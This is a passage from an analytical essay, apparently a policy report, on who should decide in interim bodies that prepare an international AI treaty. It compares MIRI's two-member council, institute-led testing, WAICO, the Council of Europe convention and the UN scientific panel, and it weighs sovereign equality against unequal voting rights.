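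The main weakness of a two-member body is that it cannot act when its members disagree. Under the MIRI agreement, either government could block the appointment of a Director-General, which would stop the technical body from starting work. This is a serious risk in an interim period, because a government with doubts about the treaty could stay in the talks and block each decision while its companies kept training AI models. A larger commission that could vote when consensus failed would be harder to block, as the test ban's rules show.

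Two members are also too few given MIRI's own account of the supply chain. Taiwan makes nearly all the processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms produce much of the memory. The Technical Governance Team says that places such as Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to be key players, yet neither has a seat on the first council. For Taiwan, the commentary suggests a special arrangement like its existing one for nuclear inspections, under which it accepts the rules of a treaty it is not party to. That might work legally, but Taiwan would be asked to admit inspectors without any vote on what they do.

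The same paper estimates that a US–Chinese agreement that nobody else followed would last perhaps a couple of years before a developer in a third country caught up. It expects the two countries to bring in nearly all others through their influence, access to computing power and, if necessary, sanctions, but says that the other permanent members of the Security Council, and other states with large economies or armies, will join only if the terms suit their interests. Giving these states seats in the interim body would be one way to find out what terms they would accept while the text can still be changed.

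### The case for starting with all signatories

MIRI also supplies the best argument for the opposite approach. It argues that a halt must cover all countries, since the least cautious developer anywhere could undo everyone else's restraint. If that is right, the interim body has to persuade dozens of governments to ratify, open their data centres and pass laws against certain research. Governments are more likely to do so for rules they helped to write. The evidence from earlier commissions is mixed, because having a vote in them seems to have encouraged states to sign more than to ratify. But an AI treaty would depend on many states for active enforcement, including export controls and searches for hidden chips, so grudging acceptance would harm it more than it harmed the high seas agreement.

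Broad membership would also give an interim body better information. Chips, researchers and customers cross borders, and an inspection method that suits a very large American data centre may not suit a rented cluster in a smaller country. Governments without frontier developers would notice some of these problems first, because they would have to apply the rules with fewer experts.

MIRI objects that the more governments must approve a change, the slower the agreement adapts. Klein and Patrick, whose work Scholefield and colleagues summarise, go further and doubt the treaty route itself. They describe negotiating and ratifying treaties as a "painstaking process" and expect governments to make more progress in the short term through voluntary declarations in several smaller groups. An open commission would also be slow, although firm deadlines could limit the delay, as they probably did for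 the criminal court's commission.

A more difficult problem for open voting is that a majority could order something a frontier state won't accept. On the book draft's council, ten members from countries with no leading developer could approve a surprise inspection in the United States or China. Both governments would know this before they signed. During an interim period the majority would have even less leverage, because a signatory that disliked the majority's decisions could decline to ratify. An open commission could therefore write rules that its most important members never adopt. The conference on the law of the sea had this problem with its seabed rules.

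### The case for starting with technical institutes

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would need the least preparation because its main decision-makers, AI safety institutes, already exist. These are public bodies that test advanced models, and by early 2025 the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada each had one or something similar. The British and American institutes had jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, which Scholefield and colleagues take as proof that public bodies can audit private models and share their findings across borders.

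Under the proposed treaty, the institutes would set the computing threshold, decide how to calculate it and test every model above the threshold during development. They would have access to parts of each model's inner workings as well as its answers. They could also ask a developer for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below an agreed level. If the institutes weren't convinced, governments would have to pause the model. Most of this, though not the mandatory pause, could start before the treaty enters into force, through domestic law or voluntary access.

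The proposal is less clear about authority. Its summary gives the network of institutes power to pause development, but its detailed provisions make governments responsible for enforcement. It also has no rule for cases where the British institute finds a model too dangerous and the American one does not. Such disagreements could be common, because each institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, and the others would have to accept its results on trust. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect that the institutes would need to recognise each other's findings, but governments would have to negotiate an agreement to do so.

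Membership would be a problem too. China, which the treaty requires as a party, had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although other researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. Most countries had nothing comparable. Scholefield and colleagues pass on a suggestion that regional institutes serve states without their own. Until those existed, the few governments that had founded institutes would in practice make the decisions, and there would be less public debate about the choice of members than in an openly political body.

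The strongest objection is that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, as the British institute itself has said. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter the result, and nobody can foresee every way a model might cause harm. A worrying score is also hard to interpret, because a model that answers expert biology questions correctly isn't necessarily dangerous, even though one that fails them is probably no help to someone making a weapon. One researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues wants tests whose results would persuade a sceptical minister, such as a controlled trial of whether people without training can do the laboratory work with a model's help.

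Even a perfect test would leave a political decision about how much risk to accept. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers letting a council of experts decide when to relax an agreement, but warns that governments might resist. A government more worried about unemployment than about rogue AI could reject the council's priorities, and governments as a group might want more or less caution than the experts. The same objection applies equally to an interim body. Scientists can estimate how much a model would help an untrained person make a pathogen, but how much help is too much depends on the risks a society will accept for the benefits.

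This suggests that the three groups are suited to different decisions. Institutes could develop and compare the tests from the first day. Frontier states would have to agree on access to their developers' models, because only they can grant it. The full group of signatories has the best claim to decide what result should trigger a pause, but its decision would be a recommendation until the treaty was in force. MIRI's draft similarly separates technical work from policy, but gives the same two governments the final decision on both.

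### How the first terms shape the next negotiation

An interim body might accept bad voting rules to save time and plan to fix them later. Its ability to fix them depends on what happens if the later talks fail. The MIRI agreement has no end date, so its existing terms would continue. Any amendment needs the consent of both original council members, the United States and China, and takes effect for every party once they agree. The European Union or India could join the council only if those two members let it in. A country that objected could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, so few would find a threat to withdraw credible.

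The book draft also lets any party block changes to the voting procedure. A change becomes binding only if every party accepts it, or if the council recommends it and no party rejects it within 90 days. The governments that benefit most from the original rules can therefore keep them in place.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends giving such agreements an expiry date. It describes a hypothetical agreement between China and the NATO countries that limits AI training for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to approve the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

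A deadline like this forces the parties to talk, but it gives an advantage to whoever minds expiry least. A government whose companies were ready to resume training could refuse both the proposed conditions and an extension, then wait for the limits to expire. Developers might also spend the last year preparing for a rapid restart, as the paper acknowledges. If the limits continued by default, governments content with them would have the advantage. Drafters could set separate defaults, so that if talks failed, the safety limits would continue but any extra votes, unlike Intelsat's, would expire.

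The organisation that proposes the conditions would have influence long before the fifth year. Its founders would choose the first staff, the staff would choose the research, and the parties would later debate proposals based on that research. Requiring the parties' approval limits this influence but does not remove it, because the other parties may have no alternative ready.

If unanimous approval seems unlikely, the paper suggests naming a smaller group of signatories whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase. It does not say which signatories to include. Governments would have the most bargaining power over who is in the group before they signed, when they could still refuse to join the agreement. If they left the choice to an interim body, that body's first members could name themselves to the group.

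## Who decides in the AI institutions that governments have already created?

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is now in its interim period. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Eight more signed at the end of July, and by November WAICO had 38 founding members. The agreement has not yet entered into force, and neither has the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024.

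Governments have also created an international network of AI safety institutes and a UN scientific panel on AI. Both do work that an interim AI body would need, such as comparing tests and advising governments, but they are not interim bodies because neither depends on a treaty.

| Institution | Position in November 2026 | Who does the work now | Interim body in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
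| WAICO | Agreement signed, not in force | Apparently China, the host state | No joint one announced |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Signed, one ratification, not in force | The Council of Europe's own committees and staff | Partly, since they also have other duties |
| Network of AI safety institutes | No treaty | The member institutes | No |
| UN scientific panel | Created by a General Assembly resolution | 40 experts | No |

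### Votes in WAICO's Council

WAICO is meant to promote cooperation and has no inspectors. Magliveras, a professor of international law who has analysed the founding agreement, says WAICO's functions include matching countries that need AI services with countries that supply them, building members' AI skills, conducting joint research and aligning technical standards, all for civilian AI. None of these functions would let WAICO demand access to a company's model. But Magliveras thinks it could write binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty, so its voting rules may come to matter more than its present tasks suggest.

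Any state can join, and the only criterion is the Council's approval. So far the membership is lopsided. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 signatories, of which 16 are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list does not include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India or any EU country.

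The agreement creates two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council's quorum is two-thirds of the members. Members first seek consensus and, if every effort to reach it fails, can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Magliveras mentions no reserved seats or extra votes, so China would have the same formal vote as Lesotho.

| Number of members | Quorum | Votes that pass a decision if only a quorum attends | Votes that block a decision if everyone attends |
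|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 13 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 13 |

If all 38 founding members ratified, 18 of them, slightly less than half, could take a decision at a meeting with the minimum attendance. The 13 African signatories would have just enough votes to block a decision at a full meeting if they voted together. They could also prevent a meeting by staying away, because the remaining 25 members would be one short of a quorum.

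The figures in the table assume that nobody abstains. If abstaining members are not counted as voting, as is the case in many organisations, even fewer votes would be enough. Magliveras warns that with three members, a single vote in favour could carry a decision. That could happen only if the other member present abstained, since one vote out of two falls short of two-thirds. He also puts the minimum for 29 members at 13 votes, but two-thirds of 20 is slightly more than 13, so a decision would need 14.

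### What a founding member has before ratification

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) announced that the 29 countries became founding members by signing. The eight later signatories were Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Founding membership has little legal effect for now, because there is no Council in which a founding member could vote and no budget to which it must contribute. Its main legal advantage is probably that a founding member can join by ratifying, whereas a state that did not sign needs the Council to approve its application.

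The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Four days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described China as the first of the 38 to approve it. Two more ratifications were still needed, and China may still have had to deposit its formal instrument.

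China seems to be doing most of the preparation for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In June, before anyone had signed, Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) cited a state news agency report that China was "stepping up preparations". According to SESEC, WAICO's leadership was still undecided after the eight late signatures, and in November China still described the preparations as under way.

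Magliveras's account of the agreement mentions no preparatory commission. China may well consult the other signatories, but they appear to have no formal right to vote on the draft rules, the first budget or the choice of staff. Signatories of the nuclear test ban had all these rights through their commission.

The signatories that ratify first will gain the most. As soon as the agreement is in force, the Council can adopt its rules of procedure and financial regulations, elect a chairperson, set the scale of contributions, admit new members and grant observer status. China and two other governments could settle all of this before the remaining 35 finish their domestic procedures. Magliveras fears that a Council of three would turn WAICO into something close to a bilateral arrangement.

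Later members could change these choices, but if consensus failed, they would need the same two-thirds majority. In a full Council of 38, the first three members and ten allies could keep the original rules in force. One benefit of the low threshold is that WAICO could start work within a year of the signing ceremony. The planners of the advisory centre on investment disputes chose a much higher threshold.

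### The committee that wrote the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its foreign ministers adopted the AI convention on 17 May 2024. A Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which started work in January 2022, negotiated the text, so it was a preparatory committee in the sense used earlier. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, the participants were the 46 members, the European Union, 11 non-member states including the United States and the Vatican, and representatives of civil society and academia.

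Almost certainly, only the 46 members could vote in the Council of Europe's AI committee. The committee's terms of reference, in the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), placed it under a general resolution on the organisation's committees. In another committee under that resolution, each member had one vote, and participants could attend but not vote. If the AI committee followed the same pattern, the United States could attend and speak but not vote.

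A smaller drafting group mattered more. The committee decided to create it at its September 2022 plenary, according to the committee's record, quoted in CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI*. The group reported to the plenary and consisted of potential parties to the convention, so non-member states such as the United States qualified but civil society organisations did not. Several of these organisations objected at the next plenary in January 2023, and the committee took note of their concerns but kept its decision.

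How the committee reached that decision is disputed. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* relays a report by the news site Euractiv that the United States had asked for a closed group to keep countries' positions private. Euractiv's anonymous sources claimed that the committee never formally decided on the request, and that the secretariat gave in to American pressure and recorded a decision anyway, because the Council of Europe wanted the United States to sign. The decision appears in the official record as properly taken, and nobody has published evidence that would settle the dispute.

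If the sources were right, the United States changed who could attend even though it had no vote, much as the United Kingdom had influenced CERN's interim council as an observer. The Council of Europe wanted the United States to sign the treaty, and it did so on the first day, 5 September 2024, but it has not ratified it.

The excluded groups lost access they were used to. *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*, an article on Verfassungsblog, says that civil society observers took part in every meeting of the earlier expert group on AI for two years. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) adds that the drafting group also excluded participants from within the Council of Europe. Some privacy is defensible, since governments find it easier to offer concessions when nobody is reporting them. But the group was writing a treaty on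 human rights and democracy, and the plenary would see the compromises only after governments had made them.

Negotiating in private did not make the talks especially quick. In September 2022 the committee had a deadline of November 2023, according to ICC Sweden's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and ministers adopted the text six months after that deadline.

### Who looks after the convention until it enters into force

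The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories to the convention as of late October 2026: 15 Council of Europe member states, five non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the European Union. Only the European Union has ratified it, which it did on 15 May 2026.

Under Article 30, the convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member state, so its ratification counts toward the five but not the three. Four more signatories have to ratify, including at least three member states.

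The convention did not create a preparatory commission, because the Council of Europe already had committees, staff and a budget. The negotiating committee continued after finishing the text, and in November 2024 it adopted a method for assessing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments can use this method to carry out the convention's duties on risk. During that time the committee acted as an interim body, since it was producing tools for a treaty that did not yet bind anyone. Its mandate ended in 2025, and a Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies succeeded it, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*.

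This saves money and time, but the voters in a standing committee are not the same as the future parties. If the usual rules apply, all 46 member states can vote in the steering committee. These include Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye, which have neither signed the convention nor joined the European Union, which signed in its own name. Canada and Japan have signed but cannot vote there because they are not members of the organisation. Once they ratify, they will have full rights in the conference of the parties, which adopts its own rules of procedure by consensus.

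States that missed the negotiations would find it harder to join the convention than to join WAICO. Under Article 31, they can join only after the convention enters into force, by invitation and with the consent of every existing party. Uruguay could sign because it had taken part in the drafting. A single party could block a country in Africa or South-East Asia that stayed out of the talks between 2022 and 2024, perhaps because it had no specialists to send. If an AI treaty had a similar clause, states that helped negotiate it would still find it easier to join long after the talks ended.

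Of the first 37 signatories of WAICO, only Georgia has so far also signed the Council of Europe convention. To host a worldwide AI inspection system, either body would first have to attract many governments that chose the other one or neither.

### A network of institutes that works without votes

The network of AI safety institutes started with a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. New members join by invitation, and China was not among the founders. Kenya has since signed the WAICO agreement.

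The network has no treaty, no voting rule and no power over its members or over developers. Its members decide what to study together, which models and languages to test, how to score the answers and what to publish. An institute that disagrees can stay out of an exercise, so no member needs a veto. The original members also decide who else can join, the only decision outsiders cannot avoid.

In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. They compared results on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Anyone could download the model, so the institutes did not need Meta's permission. Later exercises covered more languages and then AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. Much of the work was about method, because two institutes can give the same model the same questions and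 still get different results if they use different settings or graders.

An interim body would have to make the same seemingly technical choices, and it would probably begin with whatever the network had already tried. A treaty commission that adopted the network's methods unchanged would be relying on decisions that most signatories had no part in. But it would also get methods that several governments had checked against each other, which a new inspectorate could not produce in its first year. Before adopting the methods, the signatories could have their own specialists repeat a sample of the tests, which would take far less work than developing new methods.

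The network gives little guidance on access to unreleased models because it does not decide that question. Each institute negotiates with developers or relies on its own country's law, and may be unable to share the results with foreign colleagues. The network also has no procedure for stopping a release or settling disagreements about whether a model is dangerous.

### The UN panel and the American objection

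The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The Dialogue held its first session in July 2026. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality. They write a yearly report that summarises research on the risks and effects of AI. The report is supposed to inform policy without recommending any.

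In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's first members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said the UN should not dictate how AI is governed. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticised the selection of the experts as opaque.

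The panel cannot regulate a company, inspect a model or bind a government, so the United States ceded no authority to it. The American objection to overreach makes more sense as a prediction about the panel's influence. A report that most governments accept as the scientific consensus can shape later negotiations, and whoever selects the scientists has some influence over what the report treats as a serious risk.

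The complaint about selection has more substance. Candidates applied through an open call, the UN Secretary-General recommended a list of 40, and the Assembly voted on the list as a whole. Each government had an equal vote, but the Secretary-General's right to propose the names mattered more. A government that disliked three of the experts could only accept the whole list, oppose it or abstain. The panel includes two Americans, despite the American vote, and two experts from China.

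Secretary-General António Guterres claimed that the panel would let all states take part in discussions of AI on an equal footing, whatever their technical capacity. At the launch of WAICO, he said more broadly that "every nation needs a seat at the table," KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports.

The panel's report puts governments on a more equal footing in one respect, because a ministry with no AI specialists can read the same assessment as a ministry with hundreds. But the ministry without specialists still cannot test a frontier model or see what its developer has withheld, and the panel has no right to obtain that information for it. A government with a leading institute will therefore know things that are not in the report. Equal access to published science would help the signatories of an AI treaty argue about risk, but many would still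 depend on a few countries for evidence about particular models.

Magliveras raises the possibility that these institutions will influence each other. He suggests that WAICO could take part in the UN dialogue as an organisation in its own right, and that its work might become a main basis for any legal text the panel was asked to draft. The panel currently has no such task. But if an AI treaty commission asked existing bodies for draft standards, WAICO could offer a text that 38 governments supported, even if most of them had joined after the first few members wrote it.

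### Companies and civil society

Companies have no vote in any of these institutions, but they can affect them in other ways. WAICO can accept money from governments, corporations and individuals. According to Magliveras, the Council has to approve each contribution, and the money must not distort the organisation's purposes or functions. The Council can grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, according to SESEC, whose summary does not mention companies or civil society groups. A company might therefore be able to fund WAICO without any published role in its meetings, and a group that wanted to criticise the arrangement might have no right to attend.

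The Council of Europe admits civil society more readily, though the drafting group shows that governments can move the important work to meetings that exclude it. The Council also deals directly with companies, and in October 2026 it signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights in the age of AI (Council of Europe, 2026). The agreement gives Microsoft a regular channel, which many smaller groups lack, to the organisation that prepares the convention for use.

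The convention lets each party choose whether to apply its main principles to companies or address the risks from companies through other suitable measures. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles, the European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. Since private companies build nearly all the most advanced models, an interim body working under a similar clause could prepare testing methods that many parties would be free not to use on companies.

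Scientists from outside government have more say on the UN panel than in the other institutions, because they write the panel's findings themselves. They must also disclose conflicts of interest. In the network of institutes, developers have influence because they control any of their models that outsiders cannot download.

An interim testing body would probably need the developers' help and might want their money too. WAICO's rule on donations would offer limited protection in its first months, because very few governments might be judging whether a gift distorted the organisation's purposes. If the Council had three members, two could approve a donation from a company based in one of their own countries.

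## Do unequal decision rights breach sovereign equality or weaken legitimacy?

International law lets states accept unequal votes, and they have often done so. An interim AI body would therefore not breach sovereign equality just by giving some members more say than others. It is harder to tell whether such a body would have a good claim to decide and whether governments and the public would accept its decisions.

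### What the law requires

The United Nations Charter evidently treats sovereign equality as compatible with unequal votes. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members", and Article 18 gives each member one vote in the General Assembly. But the Charter also gives five named states permanent seats on the Security Council. Under Article 27, any of the five can veto a Council decision on anything except procedure, and under Article 108, any of them can stop an amendment to the Charter by not ratifying it.

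The fullest official definition of sovereign equality is in the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970). It describes states as "juridically equal", with equal rights and duties whatever their economic or political differences. It also protects their territory and independence, lets them choose their own political and economic systems, and obliges them to keep their international commitments. It does not mention voting. During the drafting, some governments argued that juridical equality promised too little given the huge military and economic gaps between states. They wanted to add each state's right to control its own natural wealth, but the final definition left this out.

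The legal theorist Hans Kelsen examined sovereign equality in 1944, after the main Allied governments called for a world organisation based on it. In his account, equality before the law means that states have the same rights and duties under the same conditions. He thought this formula nearly empty, because a rule giving privileges to any state that was a great power would satisfy it. The more useful part of the principle was autonomy, meaning that a state is not normally bound by new rules without its consent. But a state can consent in advance by joining a treaty that allows majority decisions, and must then obey even the decisions it votes against.

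In *Great powers and outlaw states*, Simpson (2004) describes how a legal order based on equality has accommodated the great powers since the early nineteenth century. He distinguishes three kinds of equality: equality before a court, equality in making the law, and an equal right to exist and choose a form of government. States have compromised most on equality in making the law. Simpson calls the result "legalised hegemony", in which weaker states recognise the special rights of a powerful few. The Security Council is the clearest example.

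Weaker states have sometimes refused such a compromise. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, the great powers wanted their own judges to sit at all times on a proposed permanent court, while judges from other countries took turns. Brazil led the opposition, and governments could not agree on the court because of this dispute. The smaller states preserved their equality, but no permanent court of this kind existed until after the First World War.

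Giving each state one vote does not guarantee equal influence either. Schouten and colleagues point out that some treaties let a single European Union delegate cast up to 27 votes, one for each member state that is a party, even if those states have sent nobody. In talks on a pandemic agreement, EU negotiators threatened to walk out if only parties that were accredited and present could vote. A small country whose only delegate is in another meeting has nobody to vote in its place.

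Unequal votes in an interim AI body would not breach the sovereign equality of states that agreed to them. Signatories could, for example, accept a founding text that gave the United States and China ten votes each. The body would breach sovereign equality if it claimed to bind a state that had never consented, even if all its members had equal votes.

### Decisions without consent

States outside the body can still object that they never agreed to its authority, even though its choices may affect them for decades. An interim AI body could define which models count as dangerous and how inspectors test them. Companies from a country with no part in those decisions might later have to pass the tests before they could buy chips or sell software abroad. By the time anyone asked for that country's consent, its only choice might be to accept the whole system or do without the technology.

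Defenders of the body can reply that no government has to sign. Governments can read the voting rules before signing, and can leave later by making clear that they will not become parties to the agreement. This is a good answer for the body's internal business, such as dues and staff. It works less well for decisions that the founding text did not foresee, because a government that agreed to help draft an inspection manual has not agreed to let a majority choose who sees its developers' models.

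Legitimacy also depends on how freely states consent. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, argue that consent can justify an institution only if it is substantially voluntary. Weak states can hardly refuse to join the World Trade Organization, for example, because staying out would do them too much harm. A signature obtained by offering access to computing power or threatening sanctions, as the MIRI researchers envisage, would be legally valid in most cases, but it would be little evidence of whether the government thought the terms fair.

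Buchanan and Keohane also question state consent because many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on. They add that even in a democracy, the link between voters and international officials is so long that public control can become nominal. That link is weaker still in an interim body, because the national parliament may not yet have voted on the treaty. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a critical study of their proposal, describes a widespread view among scholars that international institutions have gained power faster than anyone has justified it, and that state consent cannot supply the missing justification.

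Yet requiring every state to consent would be worse, because any dictatorship could then deny legitimacy to a useful institution. Buchanan and Keohane add that weak states have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than inside them. Lack of consent alone therefore doesn't make an interim body illegitimate. It matters little while the body only drafts texts that outsiders are free to reject, but much more once governments make access to chips or markets depend on those texts.

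### Those who bear the risk

AI can harm countries that have no AI industry. A model trained in California or Hangzhou could help criminals attack a hospital network in Kenya, and if the superintelligence drafts are right, a sufficiently advanced system would endanger everyone. It seems unjust for the governments that host the developers to decide what risks everyone else must run. António Guterres made a similar point at the launch of WAICO, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC.

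The best defence of unequal decision rights is that the states with frontier developers would have greater responsibilities. Only they can open the laboratories on their territory or stop a release by law, and they would probably pay most of the costs. Existing institutions recognise similar differences. Under Article 23 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly must first consider a state's contribution to peace and security when electing members of the Security Council, and must also consider geography. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), votes rise with the money a member commits. The United States has roughly a sixth of the votes, enough to block decisions that need 85%.

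This reply is weaker for an interim body than for a permanent one. IMF members commit the money that earns them their votes. But until an AI treaty enters into force, a frontier state has no duty under it to admit inspectors or restrain a company, unless it has agreed to apply those provisions early. Extra votes in the interim body would reward such a state for responsibilities it had not yet accepted and might never accept.

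Responsibility also justifies a larger say on some subjects than on others. The United States has a strong claim to help design the procedure for admitting foreign testers to an American laboratory, because it must make the procedure work and would suffer most if a model leaked. It has a much weaker claim to decide how much pandemic risk Kenya should tolerate. A government that hosts the source of a danger may have more technical knowledge, but it also has a financial interest in understating the danger.

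Equal votes for governments would not give people an equal say, however. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, would have the same vote as Tuvalu, with about 10,000. Some of the people at risk also live under governments that don't represent them. Buchanan and Keohane observe that even democracies tend to neglect the interests of foreigners, so a majority of democratic states might ignore people elsewhere.

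The right to be heard and the right to an equal vote therefore need separate justifications. States without frontier developers have a strong claim to see the drafts, speak and propose changes, because they may know about harms that states with such developers have missed. Refusing them this would be hard to justify, since hearing them takes little effort. Their claim to an equal vote depends more on what is being decided.

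### The position of latecomers

The founders of an institution can give themselves privileges that later members cannot realistically remove. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, so nearly three-quarters of its members joined after others had chosen the permanent members of the Security Council. Many were not independent states in 1945. The same could happen to countries that now lack the specialists to take part in AI talks. They would join late because of poverty, and the rules would then put them at a disadvantage for joining late.

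This practice is common in security treaties. Schouten and colleagues' comparison of treaties includes the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, under which any original party can block an amendment. An amendment to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's board at the time. Only the states entitled to attend the Antarctic Treaty's consultative meetings can vote on changes to it, and they must agree unanimously.

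Defenders of such rules can say that somebody has to write the first rules and that latecomers know the terms when they join. Nearly every country has accepted the veto in the Security Council and weighted votes in the IMF. A government that stayed out of an AI treaty to see whether inspections worked would have little ground to complain that the countries that took the risk wrote the inspection manual, though a government that had no one to send to the drafting would have much more.

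But joining shows only that a country prefers membership to isolation. The history of the Security Council better shows what latecomers can change. The Council originally had 11 members and needed seven votes to pass a decision, so the five permanent members needed two other votes. As new states joined the United Nations, they pressed for more seats. Since 1965 the Council has had 15 members and needed nine votes, so the permanent members need four others. Latecomers gained seats and bargaining power, but they could not change the veto without the consent of the states that held it.

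Latecomers to an interim AI body would be better off than later UN members in one respect, because most of the body's texts would be drafts that the first conference of the parties could reject. Early signatories would be worse off in another respect. Later UN members could read the veto in the Charter before joining, but a state might sign an AI treaty before the rules on testing, budgets or secrecy were written, and then have too few votes to influence them. The argument that every state knew the terms therefore applies only to terms that existed when it signed.

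### Urgency and lasting privilege

Powerful states can also use an emergency to get rights that they keep long after it ends. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, the governments sponsoring the Charter made clear that there would be no United Nations without the veto. Smaller countries disliked it, but after six years of war few were willing to risk having no organisation. The same five Security Council seats still carry the veto eighty years later.

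AI lends itself to this tactic because a government that insists on a fair voting rule can look reckless if a dangerous system might appear within a year or two. The states that benefit from haste may also have the best evidence of how urgent the problem is, since their developers hold the unreleased models. Other governments would have to decide whether to give up votes because of warnings they could not check.

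Haste can still be justified. Gan's model suggests that an AI pause could become unstable within two or three years as computing power grows, which makes long arguments over procedure risky. Simpson's later paper *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* (2013) considers when to restrain dominant powers because they threaten the rule of law and when their dominance might serve a more important political end. Preventing a catastrophe would be a strong candidate. Defenders of an unequal interim body can add that its mandate is temporary.

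A temporary mandate offers less protection against unequal decision rights than it appears to, because an interim body can last for decades and its members' advantages can outlast it. The test ban commission is still at work after thirty years, and the IAEA's designated seats outlived the commission that first filled them.

Extra votes could prolong the interim period. If they ended when the treaty entered into force, the governments that held them would have a reason to delay ratification. A promise that the extra votes are temporary is convincing only if they can end without those governments' agreement.

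Other governments can also ask whether the emergency requires each privilege requested. If a developer is about to release a model, a few states might need authority to arrange a test within days, but they do not need the power to choose the permanent director for the next five years. Other signatories should be suspicious of a package that requests both.

### When equal votes seem unfair

Equal votes can be unfair to the states that would bear most of the costs. Suppose 60 states sign an AI treaty and only the United States and China have frontier developers. If substantive decisions need two-thirds of the votes, any 40 of the other 58 signatories can pass one, and the two frontier states would need 19 allies to block it. The majority could draft training limits that cost American and Chinese companies billions of dollars and its own companies almost nothing. The two countries also pay about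 42% of the United Nations' regular budget under its current scale of contributions. If the AI body used a similar scale, the majority could approve large expenses and leave those two states to pay much of the bill.

This is a serious objection to majority rule in a permanent body with binding powers. It is weaker during the interim period, when the frontier states can still refuse to ratify. If they lost a vote, they would face only higher dues, which they could contest, and drafts they disliked.

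A long pause could also hurt states without developers by delaying things they might want, such as cheaper software, better medical research or help for understaffed schools. Their interests differ from those of the United States and China, but they would still have reason to think carefully before voting for the strictest limits.

A second complaint is that signatories can spend years writing duties for others and then never ratify the treaty. If votes are supposed to give people control over the rules they live under, it is odd to give an equal vote to a government that will not be bound by them.

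The best-known examples, however, are large powers, namely the United States and China in the test ban commission and the United States in the criminal court's preparatory commission. Extra votes for the strongest states would have made this problem worse. The complaint supports tying votes to the duties a state has accepted, whatever its size.

Even that principle has limits during preparation, because a government may intend to ratify and then lose a vote in its parliament. It may also need to influence the rules to win that vote. Cutting off its voting rights immediately would penalize the countries whose legislatures examine treaties most carefully, while a government that could ratify by decree would keep its voting rights.

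### A standard without equal votes

These objections conflict, so a fair judgement needs a standard that can weigh them together. Buchanan and Keohane reject consent alone as that standard, but they also reject the idea that an international institution must give everyone in the world an equal say, because no worldwide public exists to debate its decisions and no political structure could carry them out. Under their "Complex Standard", an institution can be legitimate without being perfectly just, provided people have moral reasons to respect its rules even when they would have chosen different ones.

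| Requirement | Meaning | Question for an interim AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing consent | Democratic states that respect rights go on supporting the institution | Do democracies without frontier developers still take part? |
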